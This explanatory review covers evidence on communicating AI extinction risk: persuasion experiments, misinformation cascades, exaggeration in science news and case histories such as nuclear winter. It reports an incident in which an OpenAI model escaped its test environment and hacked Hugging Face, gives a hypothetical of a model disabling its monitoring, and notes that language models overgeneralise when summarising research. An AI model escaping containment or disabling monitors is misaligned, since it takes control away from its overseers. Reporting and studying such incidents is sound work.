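In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

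The study had no control group, and participants answered the same question twice in one session, so many could guess which way the researchers hoped their answers would change. The study also counted participants as more aware if they placed AI higher on a list of possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time, and 40% did. But this measure treated a fall as no change, so some people would have counted as more aware even if everyone had answered at random. The change in the average estimate doesn't have this flaw.

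For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI in a study of 1,200 Americans that included a control group. All three messages made people see more risk than people in the control group saw, and the fearful message had the largest effect. All three also raised support for regulating AI, but the hopeful message raised it most, apparently because it also convinced people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

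The best tone therefore depends on what the communicator wants people to support. The results also suggest that a warning is less persuasive when it leaves out the remedy. Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk than other people but supported regulation less, so frightening them further may not help. She was reluctant to base firm advice on a single study.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Around 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

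The 89 participants twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, choosing from seven ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Of these, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it could only move in large jumps because the ranges were so wide.

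The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Reporting only that a Harvard audience put the risk at 70% turns this conditional estimate into a prediction. The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and their median estimate was already 50% before it started. Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure of answering right after hearing them from the speaker.

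People who said they had known little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 moved up and none moved down, while two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up. This could be because newcomers learn more from a talk, but the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so someone who had just changed their mind might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

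A warning can also worsen people's opinion of AI without clearly changing what they believe about the danger it describes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), one group of 97 Americans read a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the results were inconclusive on whether their views about loss of human control did.

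Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The answers about safety testing were about 37 times more probable if people's views had changed than if they hadn't. The answers about AI's effect on society were over 147,000 times more probable. The result about society is also more secure because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing and loss of control were different after reading, which could explain some of the change in those answers, or the lack of it.

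The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI that either did or did not describe AI systems as if they were people. The difference in wording had little or no effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such language may help fears about AI spread by making imaginary machine minds vivid, but calls for more evidence. What a text says about AI seems to matter much more than whether it says that AI "thinks", at least in a single reading.

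### Making a distant danger feel close

If extinction feels too remote, a communicator can try to make it feel closer. One team gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and the other describing the scale of the problem with statistics. Both versions raised concern about AI, but the single-victim version raised it more, and readers found it more vivid.

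The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Unlike the others, it was set in the future and didn't come from a news report, so a warning can describe a victim even if the harm hasn't happened. This appears to conflict with the finding that charity appeals about one person do no better than appeals about many. But those appeals ask for money, and people can be concerned about AI without giving any.

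The story's result also seems to conflict with the therapist message's failure in the October 2025 test, but that message was a single sentence, and people judged it against other messages instead of reporting their own concern before and after. A reader of the results objected more fundamentally that raising concern is a good aim only if people also come to understand something true. A vivid story about a nerve agent might make someone worry about AI without helping them understand how it could cause human extinction.

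A more ambitious approach makes the listener the main character. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story about how a policy failure would affect them. It writes the opening and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Another, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants wrote their own story on the subject with the system, some read an expert's story about it, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

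The table shows how much more the personal story changed people's views than each alternative did, in standard deviations.

| Effect of the personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, compared with an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
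| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The personal story made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it strongly changed policy opinions on only one of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also measured opinions with seven questions in the second experiment and only two in the first, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from the subject.

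*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) found that letters about climate change written as if by a parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger. In the experiment, 1,654 American parents read either a factual report about two possible climates in 2050 or AI-written letters describing the same futures, from a stranger or from their own child, grown up. Compared with the report, both kinds of letter made parents feel more for future generations, but neither detectably raised support for climate policy or donations from a 50-cent bonus.

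The letters also made the better of the two futures seem less likely. This may explain why greater empathy didn't lead to more support, since people have less reason to support a remedy they have lost faith in. That part of the analysis was exploratory. The main comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers kept only parents who had read about both futures, and more of them remained in the report group than in either letter group.

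None of these personal stories was about extinction, which is harder to write about this way because nobody is left to describe life afterwards. A story could still follow someone who, in the months before a catastrophe, loses their job to an AI system and then notices that nobody seems able to switch it off. It might make the danger feel close, but the science funding result suggests that this wouldn't necessarily change which laws people support.

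### Sharing a message and acting on it

The largest comparison of messages about a global threat comes from climate research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches that experts had suggested on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some were messages to read, and others were exercises, such as writing a letter to someone in a future generation. A control group read a passage of literature.

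| What the researchers measured | Most effective approach | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Work done to plant trees | None | None |

For the last measure, participants could do a dull, effortful task, searching through numbers for a particular pattern. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight. No approach produced more trees than the control condition. Four appeared to reduce the number, including the most effective approach for each of the other three outcomes.

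Some approaches may have reduced tree planting because they took the longest and people ran out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for length, five of the shorter approaches seemed to increase planting, though some of the negative effects remained. They hadn't planned this analysis, and it can't rule out other differences between short and long exercises. The failure to increase effort is therefore less certain, but the gap between sharing and effort still suggests that shares are an unreliable measure of a campaign's success.

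Reading gloomy material made participants in the negative emotion group more willing to share a tip that eating less meat and dairy reduces carbon emissions. The experiment didn't test whether they would share the gloomy material itself.

Averages also hide a conflict between sharing and agreement. Negative emotions seemed to lower support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it. Yet the increase in willingness to share extended even to people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. A campaigner who looked only at shares would mistake this sharing for agreement.

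A later comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, also found that the best approach depends on the goal. Giving people feedback about their carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, though environmental organisations promote it widely. For AI, this means a result about worry, such as Georgiadis's, is weak evidence about how many people will write to a legislator.

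### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics would object to extinction messages even if they worked. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* had the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

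*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

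The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. But in the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. A real effect of the size found in the second experiment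 should have shown up again.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a person who worries more about extinction worries less about bias. But people can rate every danger as serious, because rating one highly doesn't require rating another lower. When they must rank extinction against other issues, it drops down the list. Legislative committees have limited hearings and foundations have limited budgets, so extinction could displace other subjects there even if it doesn't in people's minds.

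According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues apply the distraction argument to institutions, saying that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, partly because attention to present harms has held steady or even grown alongside talk of extinction. This is some evidence against distraction in politics, but not proof, since present harms might have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

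### Whether talk of jobs leads to the larger warning

Following the advice to lead with present harms, such as those to jobs and children, may distract people from extinction. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read only about immediate harms, but the published analysis concentrates on the effects of extinction headlines.

Trippenbach and colleagues think everyday concerns about AI can lead to policies that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. AI ranks low among the public's priorities in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, and politicians have little reason to resist the technology industry over an issue few voters care about. Anger about a present harm could give them a reason to act. After a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, for example, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would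 also help against an AI system that could cause a catastrophe.

The researchers compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one cause. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and concede that a campaign could produce only age limits for chatbots.

Their best example, however, is about children rather than jobs, the theme that scored highest. Safety tests and audits don't help someone who loses their job to an AI system that works perfectly. People worried about their jobs may reasonably ask for retraining, better unemployment benefits or a tax on automation, none of which would keep a dangerous system under control. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the children theme may be the better choice even though it scored lower, because the rules it suggests are closer to those meant to prevent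 extinction.

Another objection is about honesty. A participant in an online discussion argued that people have a right to know about the danger, and that nobody regrets having learned about climate change in the 1990s. A campaign that talks about jobs in public and extinction in private would also repeat the double message Gleiberman criticised in effective altruism. Campaigners can avoid this by saying publicly that they worry about both.

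Focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closest to testing whether concern about AI's current problems leads to concern about catastrophic risks (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show how they feel as they listen. The research firm's script began with current problems, such as jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy, and used the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks and then regulation.

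In July, the approach failed at the second step, which was to make catastrophe plausible. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, more was known about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering.

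Engagious gives no sample size or scores and had no control group. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, so these changes may have affected the result. Still, jobs were in both versions and catastrophe became believable only in the second, so worry about jobs was not enough by itself. The result also fits the researchers' explanation of why *The Day After* worked, which is that people take a catastrophe more seriously if they know of something like it.

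In the July groups, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a way to turn systems off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific rules. A campaign for these policies may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause human extinction. A campaign for a more drastic measure, such as a long halt to AI development, would need to, because concerns about privacy or even jobs can hardly justify one.

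None of these studies compared a message about jobs, a message about catastrophe, and one that starts with jobs and moves on to catastrophe. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to one of the three, then ask what they believed about both subjects, which policies they supported, and what they remembered a month later.

So far, the dial tests suggest that a message about jobs alone will replace the warning about catastrophe. Such a message can be accurate, popular and useful, but it gives listeners no reason to conclude that AI might end humanity. A message that begins with jobs may lead people to consider the larger danger if it then states that danger plainly and describes a real incident that makes it believable.

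## Records of what people click, share and print

People in the persuasion experiments read a message because a researcher paid them to. In ordinary life they can scroll past it, and records from platforms, newspapers and search engines show what millions of people did outside a study. Their weakness is that nobody assigned the messages at random. If alarming stories get more shares than careful ones, they may also be newer, come from bigger outlets or describe more interesting events. A larger sample doesn't show which of these differences explains the sharing.

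### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known evidence that false claims spread faster than true ones comes from Twitter. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. A cascade is a tweet that makes a claim, together with all its direct and indirect retweets. The researchers looked for replies linking to one of six fact-checking sites, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and used the site's verdict to label the claim true, false or mixed.

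Cascades of true claims rarely grew beyond 1,000 people, while the largest 1% of false-claim cascades routinely involved between 1,000 and 100,000. These figures count only people who tweeted or retweeted a claim, and many more will have seen it. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After adjusting for differences between the accounts that posted the claims, such as account age and number of followers, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

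Novelty is a more likely explanation for the gap than popular or automated accounts. The researchers compared the rumours that about 5,000 users retweeted with a sample of the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from what the users had seen than true ones did, and drew replies that expressed more surprise. People who spread false claims had fewer followers and tweeted less, and the gap remained when the researchers removed automated accounts.

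Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim that novelty causes retweets. If it does, people will be less likely to share an honest warning after it has been repeated many times, while someone willing to make things up can always supply a new date or disaster.

Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that somebody doubts, so the true stories in the sample may not resemble ordinary news. To test this, three students labelled another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and false claims again spread more. But a rumour-detecting program had selected those cascades, so they were still rumours.

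A more serious limitation is that one story can produce many cascades. If ten people post the same claim separately and nobody retweets them, that counts as ten cascades of one person each. True claims were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. A true story can therefore reach a large audience through thousands of cascades, each much smaller than one big false cascade. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook counted shares per rumour and found that true rumours had more. Vosoughi and colleagues mention this result but consider it inconclusive, partly because the sample was smaller and predates the growth of false news after 2013.

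The comparison is also between true and false claims, not between accurate and simple ones. True and false claims can both be short or elaborate, and a headline that leaves "tentative" out of a forecast might well pass a fact-check. The Twitter data are therefore only indirect evidence that a careful warning about AI spreads less than a crude one.

### Bigger cascades of the same shape

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false cascades had greater depth, breadth and structural virality than true ones. A cascade's depth is its longest chain of retweets, and its breadth is the largest number of people at any one distance from the original post. Structural virality is low when one account broadcasts to everybody and high when a story passes from person to person.

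But bigger cascades tend to score higher on every measure. A cascade of three people, for example, can't be ten retweets deep. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, sampled the same data so that the true and false cascades had identical sizes, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* gives the example of a false story and a true story that each reach 100 people. The false story was more likely to reach that many, but the two spread in much the same way.

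The method can detect real differences in shape. The differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained when Juul and Ugander applied it.

Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a set of slides from a talk, explains the result with a model of an epidemic. The argument is easiest to follow with three people. At each moment, either somebody new shares the story, with probability *p*, or someone who has been sharing it loses interest, with probability 1 − *p*. For a cascade to end with exactly three people, there must be two new shares after the original post and three losses of interest. These events can come in two different orders, and each order has the same probability:

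*p*² × (1 − *p*)³

A more infectious story has a higher *p*, which changes how often a cascade of three people occurs. But whatever the value of *p*, Ann tells Bob and Bob tells Cat in half of these cascades, and Ann tells both of them in the other half.

A small advantage at each step can produce a large difference in cascade size. Suppose each person who shares a true story prompts, on average, 0.5 others to share it (an invented figure). The average cascade is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2 people. If a false story spreads the same way but is 70% more infectious, each person prompts 0.85 others, and the average cascade is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 people, more than three times as many.

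The part of the original claim that still holds is that people were more inclined to pass on false rumours than true ones, at least on Twitter in those years. This leads to different advice. Ugander points out that restraining accounts with huge followings, or flagging stories that have come through long chains of shares, would slow true news as much as false. He prefers measures that make people less likely to share something false, such as asking them to think about its accuracy first. False rumours have no special route that a warning could copy, so someone giving a warning has to make each listener slightly more likely to repeat it.

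Findings about the shape of cascades also depend on guesswork. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, so researchers must infer who saw the story from whom. Vosoughi and colleagues used a method that assumes people only retweet accounts they follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt 28,062 of the same cascades under nine other sets of assumptions, which gave different weight to how popular each possible source was and how recently it had posted. For cascades of more than about 100 people, the old and new versions shared fewer than a fifth of their combined links. The number of people in a cascade doesn't depend on these guesses, so the finding that false stories had bigger cascades is more reliable than any finding about the cascades' depth.

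A campaign has the same difficulty finding out who spread its warning. Using a separate set of Twitter data, DeVerna and colleagues listed the most influential 5% of accounts twice, first by giving the original poster all the credit for reshares and then by estimating the steps in between. Of all the accounts that appeared on either list, only about a tenth appeared on both.

### How the platform shapes what spreads

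On Facebook, misinformation spread more slowly than other material. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, examined the roughly one billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021, using Facebook's records of how each one travelled. Misinformation relied on a small number of very active users and passed through long chains of friends, though it still reached millions of people. Other material spread mainly through Pages, which celebrities and news organisations use to broadcast to an unlimited number of followers.

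The researchers think Facebook's own rules probably explain much of this difference. Facebook reduced the visibility of later posts from any Page that posted misinformation twice in 90 days, or any Group that did so three times, but largely left ordinary users' sharing alone. Misinformation also fell sharply in the periods around the election when Facebook moderated most aggressively, though other things were changing in those weeks too. The academics on the team asked Meta, which owns Facebook and employed several of their co-authors, for more details of what it had done, but didn't get them. Even so, the contrast with Twitter makes it hard to believe that falsehoods spread at the same speed regardless of platform.

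González-Bailón and colleagues also object to measuring reach by shares, because most people look at posts without sharing them. A warning that a million people read but almost nobody reshared would look like a failure in the Twitter data.

False stories can also get more shares each than true ones while making up almost none of what people share. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* covers 60 million tweets connected with France's 2017 presidential election. Only 4,888 of them, about one in 12,000, linked to a known fake news story. (The paper gives the share as 0.081%, which is ten times too high.) But fake stories averaged 27 shares each, compared with 7 for articles debunking them. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of false stories, because the researchers may have missed some debunking articles in other newspapers and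 because a correction is duller than most true news.

A share may also show mainly which side a person is on. Cheng and Jin (2025), in *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information*, analysed 388,722 reposts of messages about the risks of genetically modified organisms on the Chinese platform Weibo. Users tended to repost from people who shared their attitude, and opponents of the technology did so most, although many messages also spread between people with different attitudes. The study focused on who reposted from whom and does not show whether accurate messages did better. Its results do suggest that share counts can mislead, because a warning about AI could collect thousands of shares from people who were already worried and reach hardly anyone else.

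### From the paper to the press release to the newspaper

Researchers can see where a distortion in news coverage began by comparing the scientific paper, the press release and the news story. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research, which 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did.

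| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice more direct than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures suggest that much of the exaggeration in science news, for which journalists often get the blame, is introduced before the story reaches them. If 100 correlational studies each led to one press release and one news story, the 33 exaggerated releases would produce about 27 exaggerated stories, and the 67 accurate releases would produce about 12. So about 27 of the 39 exaggerated stories would follow an exaggerated release. If every release were accurate and journalists exaggerated 18% of the time, there would be 18 exaggerated stories instead of 39.

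The condition in that last sentence is far from certain, because the audit was observational. Some research is easy for anyone to exaggerate, and a scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter. If so, correcting the press release would prevent fewer exaggerated stories than the arithmetic suggests. The same group later ran a randomised trial to settle such questions, but press offices had become more careful by then. The audit also measured fidelity to the paper's claims, not whether those claims were accurate.

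Newspapers added their own distortion in the 12 exaggerated stories that followed accurate releases. But the larger share of the problem starts in the releases, and is fairly easy to reduce because press officers usually write them with the scientists' help. Researchers who warn about AI can't control newspaper headlines in the same way, but they write their own abstracts, blog posts and social media threads, and can check before publication whether each keeps the "could" and the "if" in the paper.

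### Summaries written by machines

Language models can now summarize research as a press office does, and they make some of the same mistakes. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee published an audit of 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original text. For example, a trial might report that a treatment "was effective" in the patients who took part, and a summary might say that it "is effective", which sounds like a claim about everyone. A summary could also turn a finding into a recommendation.

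Most of the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries with summaries by human experts, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the machine summaries. This doesn't mean the rate was nearly five times as high. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, five times the odds would mean that about 55% of the machine summaries did.

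Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Both results are surprising, and they make it less likely that a better instruction or a newer model will solve the problem.

Testing for a change of tense is strict, since many readers will take "is effective" to mean "was effective in this trial". Peters and Chin-Yee assessed the summaries but did not measure what readers believed after reading them. Companies have since replaced the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. But the newer model in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains also made cautious claims sound more confident, so the tendency probably persists.

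Much of the evidence about dangerous AI behaviour is easy to distort in this way. Suppose a laboratory reports that one model tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of runs of an artificial test. The summary "AI models disable their monitoring" would be an overgeneralisation of the kind Peters and Chin-Yee counted, because it omits the test, the single model and the 95% of runs in which the model made no such attempt. Sceptics who look up the original can then fairly criticise whoever repeated the summary, and they may also blame the laboratory, which never made that claim.

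### A clear conclusion during a measles outbreak

An audit can show that a retelling left something out, but not whether readers would have passed on a fuller version. The best evidence on that from real sharing comes from a study of vaccine news published in 2016. After a measles outbreak began at Disneyland in California in December 2014, David Broniatowski, Karen Hilyard and Mark Dredze collected 4,581 news articles about vaccines and the diseases they prevent. They recorded whether each article had a bottom-line meaning, statistics or a story about a person, and how often people had shared it on Facebook.

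The most widely shared articles stated a bottom line. Articles with statistics were also shared more than those without, while stories about people made little difference. This is roughly what fuzzy-trace theory predicts, since it proposes that people form separate memories of gist and detail. A writer with room for both a bottom line and statistics therefore has no obvious reason to cut the numbers to make the point clear.

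The researchers couldn't assign conclusions to articles at random, so other differences between the articles may explain some of the sharing. Large newspapers may be more likely to state a conclusion and also have more readers to share it, and a well-written article probably has both a clear point and good figures. A false conclusion, such as "vaccines cause autism", can also be as clear as a true one, such as "vaccines prevent measles", so the result is evidence that clarity helps an article spread but not that truth does.

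A reader in California in early 2015 could also act on an article about measles by checking whether their children were vaccinated. An article about extinction can state its conclusion just as plainly and still leave the reader with nothing to do. Usefulness may therefore have helped the vaccine articles, as Aird expects it to help ideas survive. A warning about AI might gain more from a bottom line that includes the remedy, such as "AI could escape our control, so governments should test it before release".

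### Searches for "AI extinction"

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms, to see whether prominent warnings about AI led people to look up the subject. They charted worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Interest grew unevenly from a very low base and peaked in late May 2023, when researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November had little effect.

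Trippenbach and colleagues then added "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" to the chart. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at about the same time. They take this as evidence that a concrete tragedy got people interested in regulation after warnings of extinction had failed to.

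The timing fits that reading, but the data are weak. Google Trends scales each chart so that the highest point is 100, whether that point stands for a thousand searches or a million. A term can look flat just because it shares a chart with something far more popular. The paper describes the lines but doesn't give their values, so a reader can't tell from the text how large the difference was.

The choice of phrase also matters. Someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might have searched for "will AI kill us", "AI risk" or the name of a scientist who signed it. None of these searches would count, and neither would searches in other languages. Trippenbach and colleagues also noticed a small rise in "AI extinction" searches in August 2025 and treat it as a side effect of the interest in suicide. It isn't obvious why news of a suicide would lead people to search for extinction, which is a reason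 to be careful in interpreting any of these rises.

People also search more for events than for ideas. A reader who hears that a boy has died and his parents are suing will want to know what happened and can search for the details. The statement on extinction was a single sentence, so anyone who heard it on the evening news had heard the whole statement. Low search interest is therefore compatible with either widespread worry or widespread indifference.

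Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting public involvement. They suggest asking the same survey questions over several years and tracking campaign groups' donations and membership. Their series also ends in September 2025, so it can't show whether interest changed after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That incident would be a better test of their argument than anything in the chart, because it was a concrete event with a named victim and was about losing control of AI.

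## Case histories of nuclear winter, the climate deadline, COVID-19 and an asteroid

Records of clicks and shares usually end before scientists revise a warning or its deadline passes. The histories of nuclear winter, the "12 years" climate deadline, the early advice on COVID-19 and the asteroid 2024 YR4 cover longer periods. Each begins with claims that researchers had worked out in some detail, but the public got a much shorter version.

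Nobody can rerun 1983 with a less vivid magazine article about nuclear winter to see what the wording changed. These cases are also famous, and warnings tend to become famous because they spread or went wrong, so the cases may not be typical. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. If one simplified warning reached millions of people and still explained how the harm would happen, then simplifying a warning doesn't always remove that explanation.

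The table shows what happened to the six parts of each warning in one short version.

| Part | Nuclear winter: Sagan's magazine article | Climate: "12 years" | COVID-19: "flatten the curve" | Asteroid: "projected to hit the Moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen | Kept | Changed from 1.5°C of warming to catastrophe | Kept | Kept |
| Mechanism | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| How likely | None to keep | Lost | Lost | Changed from 4.3% to a projection |
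| By when | None to keep | Changed from a range to its earliest year | Lost | Kept |
| How sure | Partly kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| What should be done | Kept | Kept in outline | Kept | None to keep |

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) modelled how this would affect the climate in *Nuclear Winter*. They chose a number of warheads and targets, estimated how much would burn and how much soot would rise, and put these estimates into models built for volcanic eruptions. In simulated wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring months of frost in summer. The results were, as the researchers said, "necessarily imprecise", because they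 treated the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds, seasons or oceans.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the five authors, wrote the popular version. It appeared on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, nearly eight weeks before the journal *Science* printed the paper. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, more than 10 million Americans received the issue, whose cover showed a half-darkened Earth and the question "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?"

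In *Nuclear Winter*, a magazine article for millions of readers, Sagan (1983) explained how smoke would cool the ground and admitted that nobody knew how many megatons a real war would involve. He also argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other. In a longer essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he called for cuts to "a small percentage" of existing arsenals. The magazine article kept most of the warning, probably because Sagan knew the research and had several pages to explain it.

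The dispute was about the publicity. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* recounts that the day after the article appeared, Sagan told an audience of scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished his subject were only a ghost story. The organisers had hired a public relations firm. A hostile account by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, complains that Sagan "scooped" his own scientific paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes scores of newspaper reports, magazine articles and television segments that followed.

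Sagan could reply that about a hundred scientists had examined the results at a closed meeting that April, and that the paper was already in press. But a reporter who wanted a second opinion in November couldn't send the paper to an outside expert. Sagan himself wrote in his *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* (1983), that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than claims with lower stakes.

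Three years later, the atmospheric scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a reappraisal in the same journal. Their model included winds and oceans, and it produced roughly a third of the summer cooling that the 1983 paper had calculated for its main case. They judged the global apocalypse originally predicted to be extremely improbable and suggested that conditions after a nuclear war would be more like autumn than winter.

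"Nuclear autumn" was a simplification too, and arguably a worse one. The phrase makes people think of falling leaves, but a July 10 degrees colder than normal can destroy a harvest. An international committee of scientists had concluded in 1985 that famine could kill more people than the explosions. A reader who remembered only the phrase would have the temperature change about right but could miss the danger to billions of people.

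Sagan damaged his own credibility in January 1991 by warning that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf but didn't rise high enough to spread the effect that far. He later listed the prediction among his mistakes. Critics have used it against the nuclear winter theory ever since, although burning oil wells and burning cities differ in how much smoke they send into the upper atmosphere.

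In *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era* (1993), Sagan and Turco argued that the remaining arsenals were still large enough to be a serious threat. Modern climate models have given the idea new support. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, if countries stopped trading food.

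These estimates depend heavily on how much soot rises above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and found that far less soot would rise that high. Supporters of the larger estimates replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. In a 2025 review, the US National Academies called for better data on these questions. Today's warning is based on better climate models than Sagan's was, but it still depends on disputed assumptions about fire.

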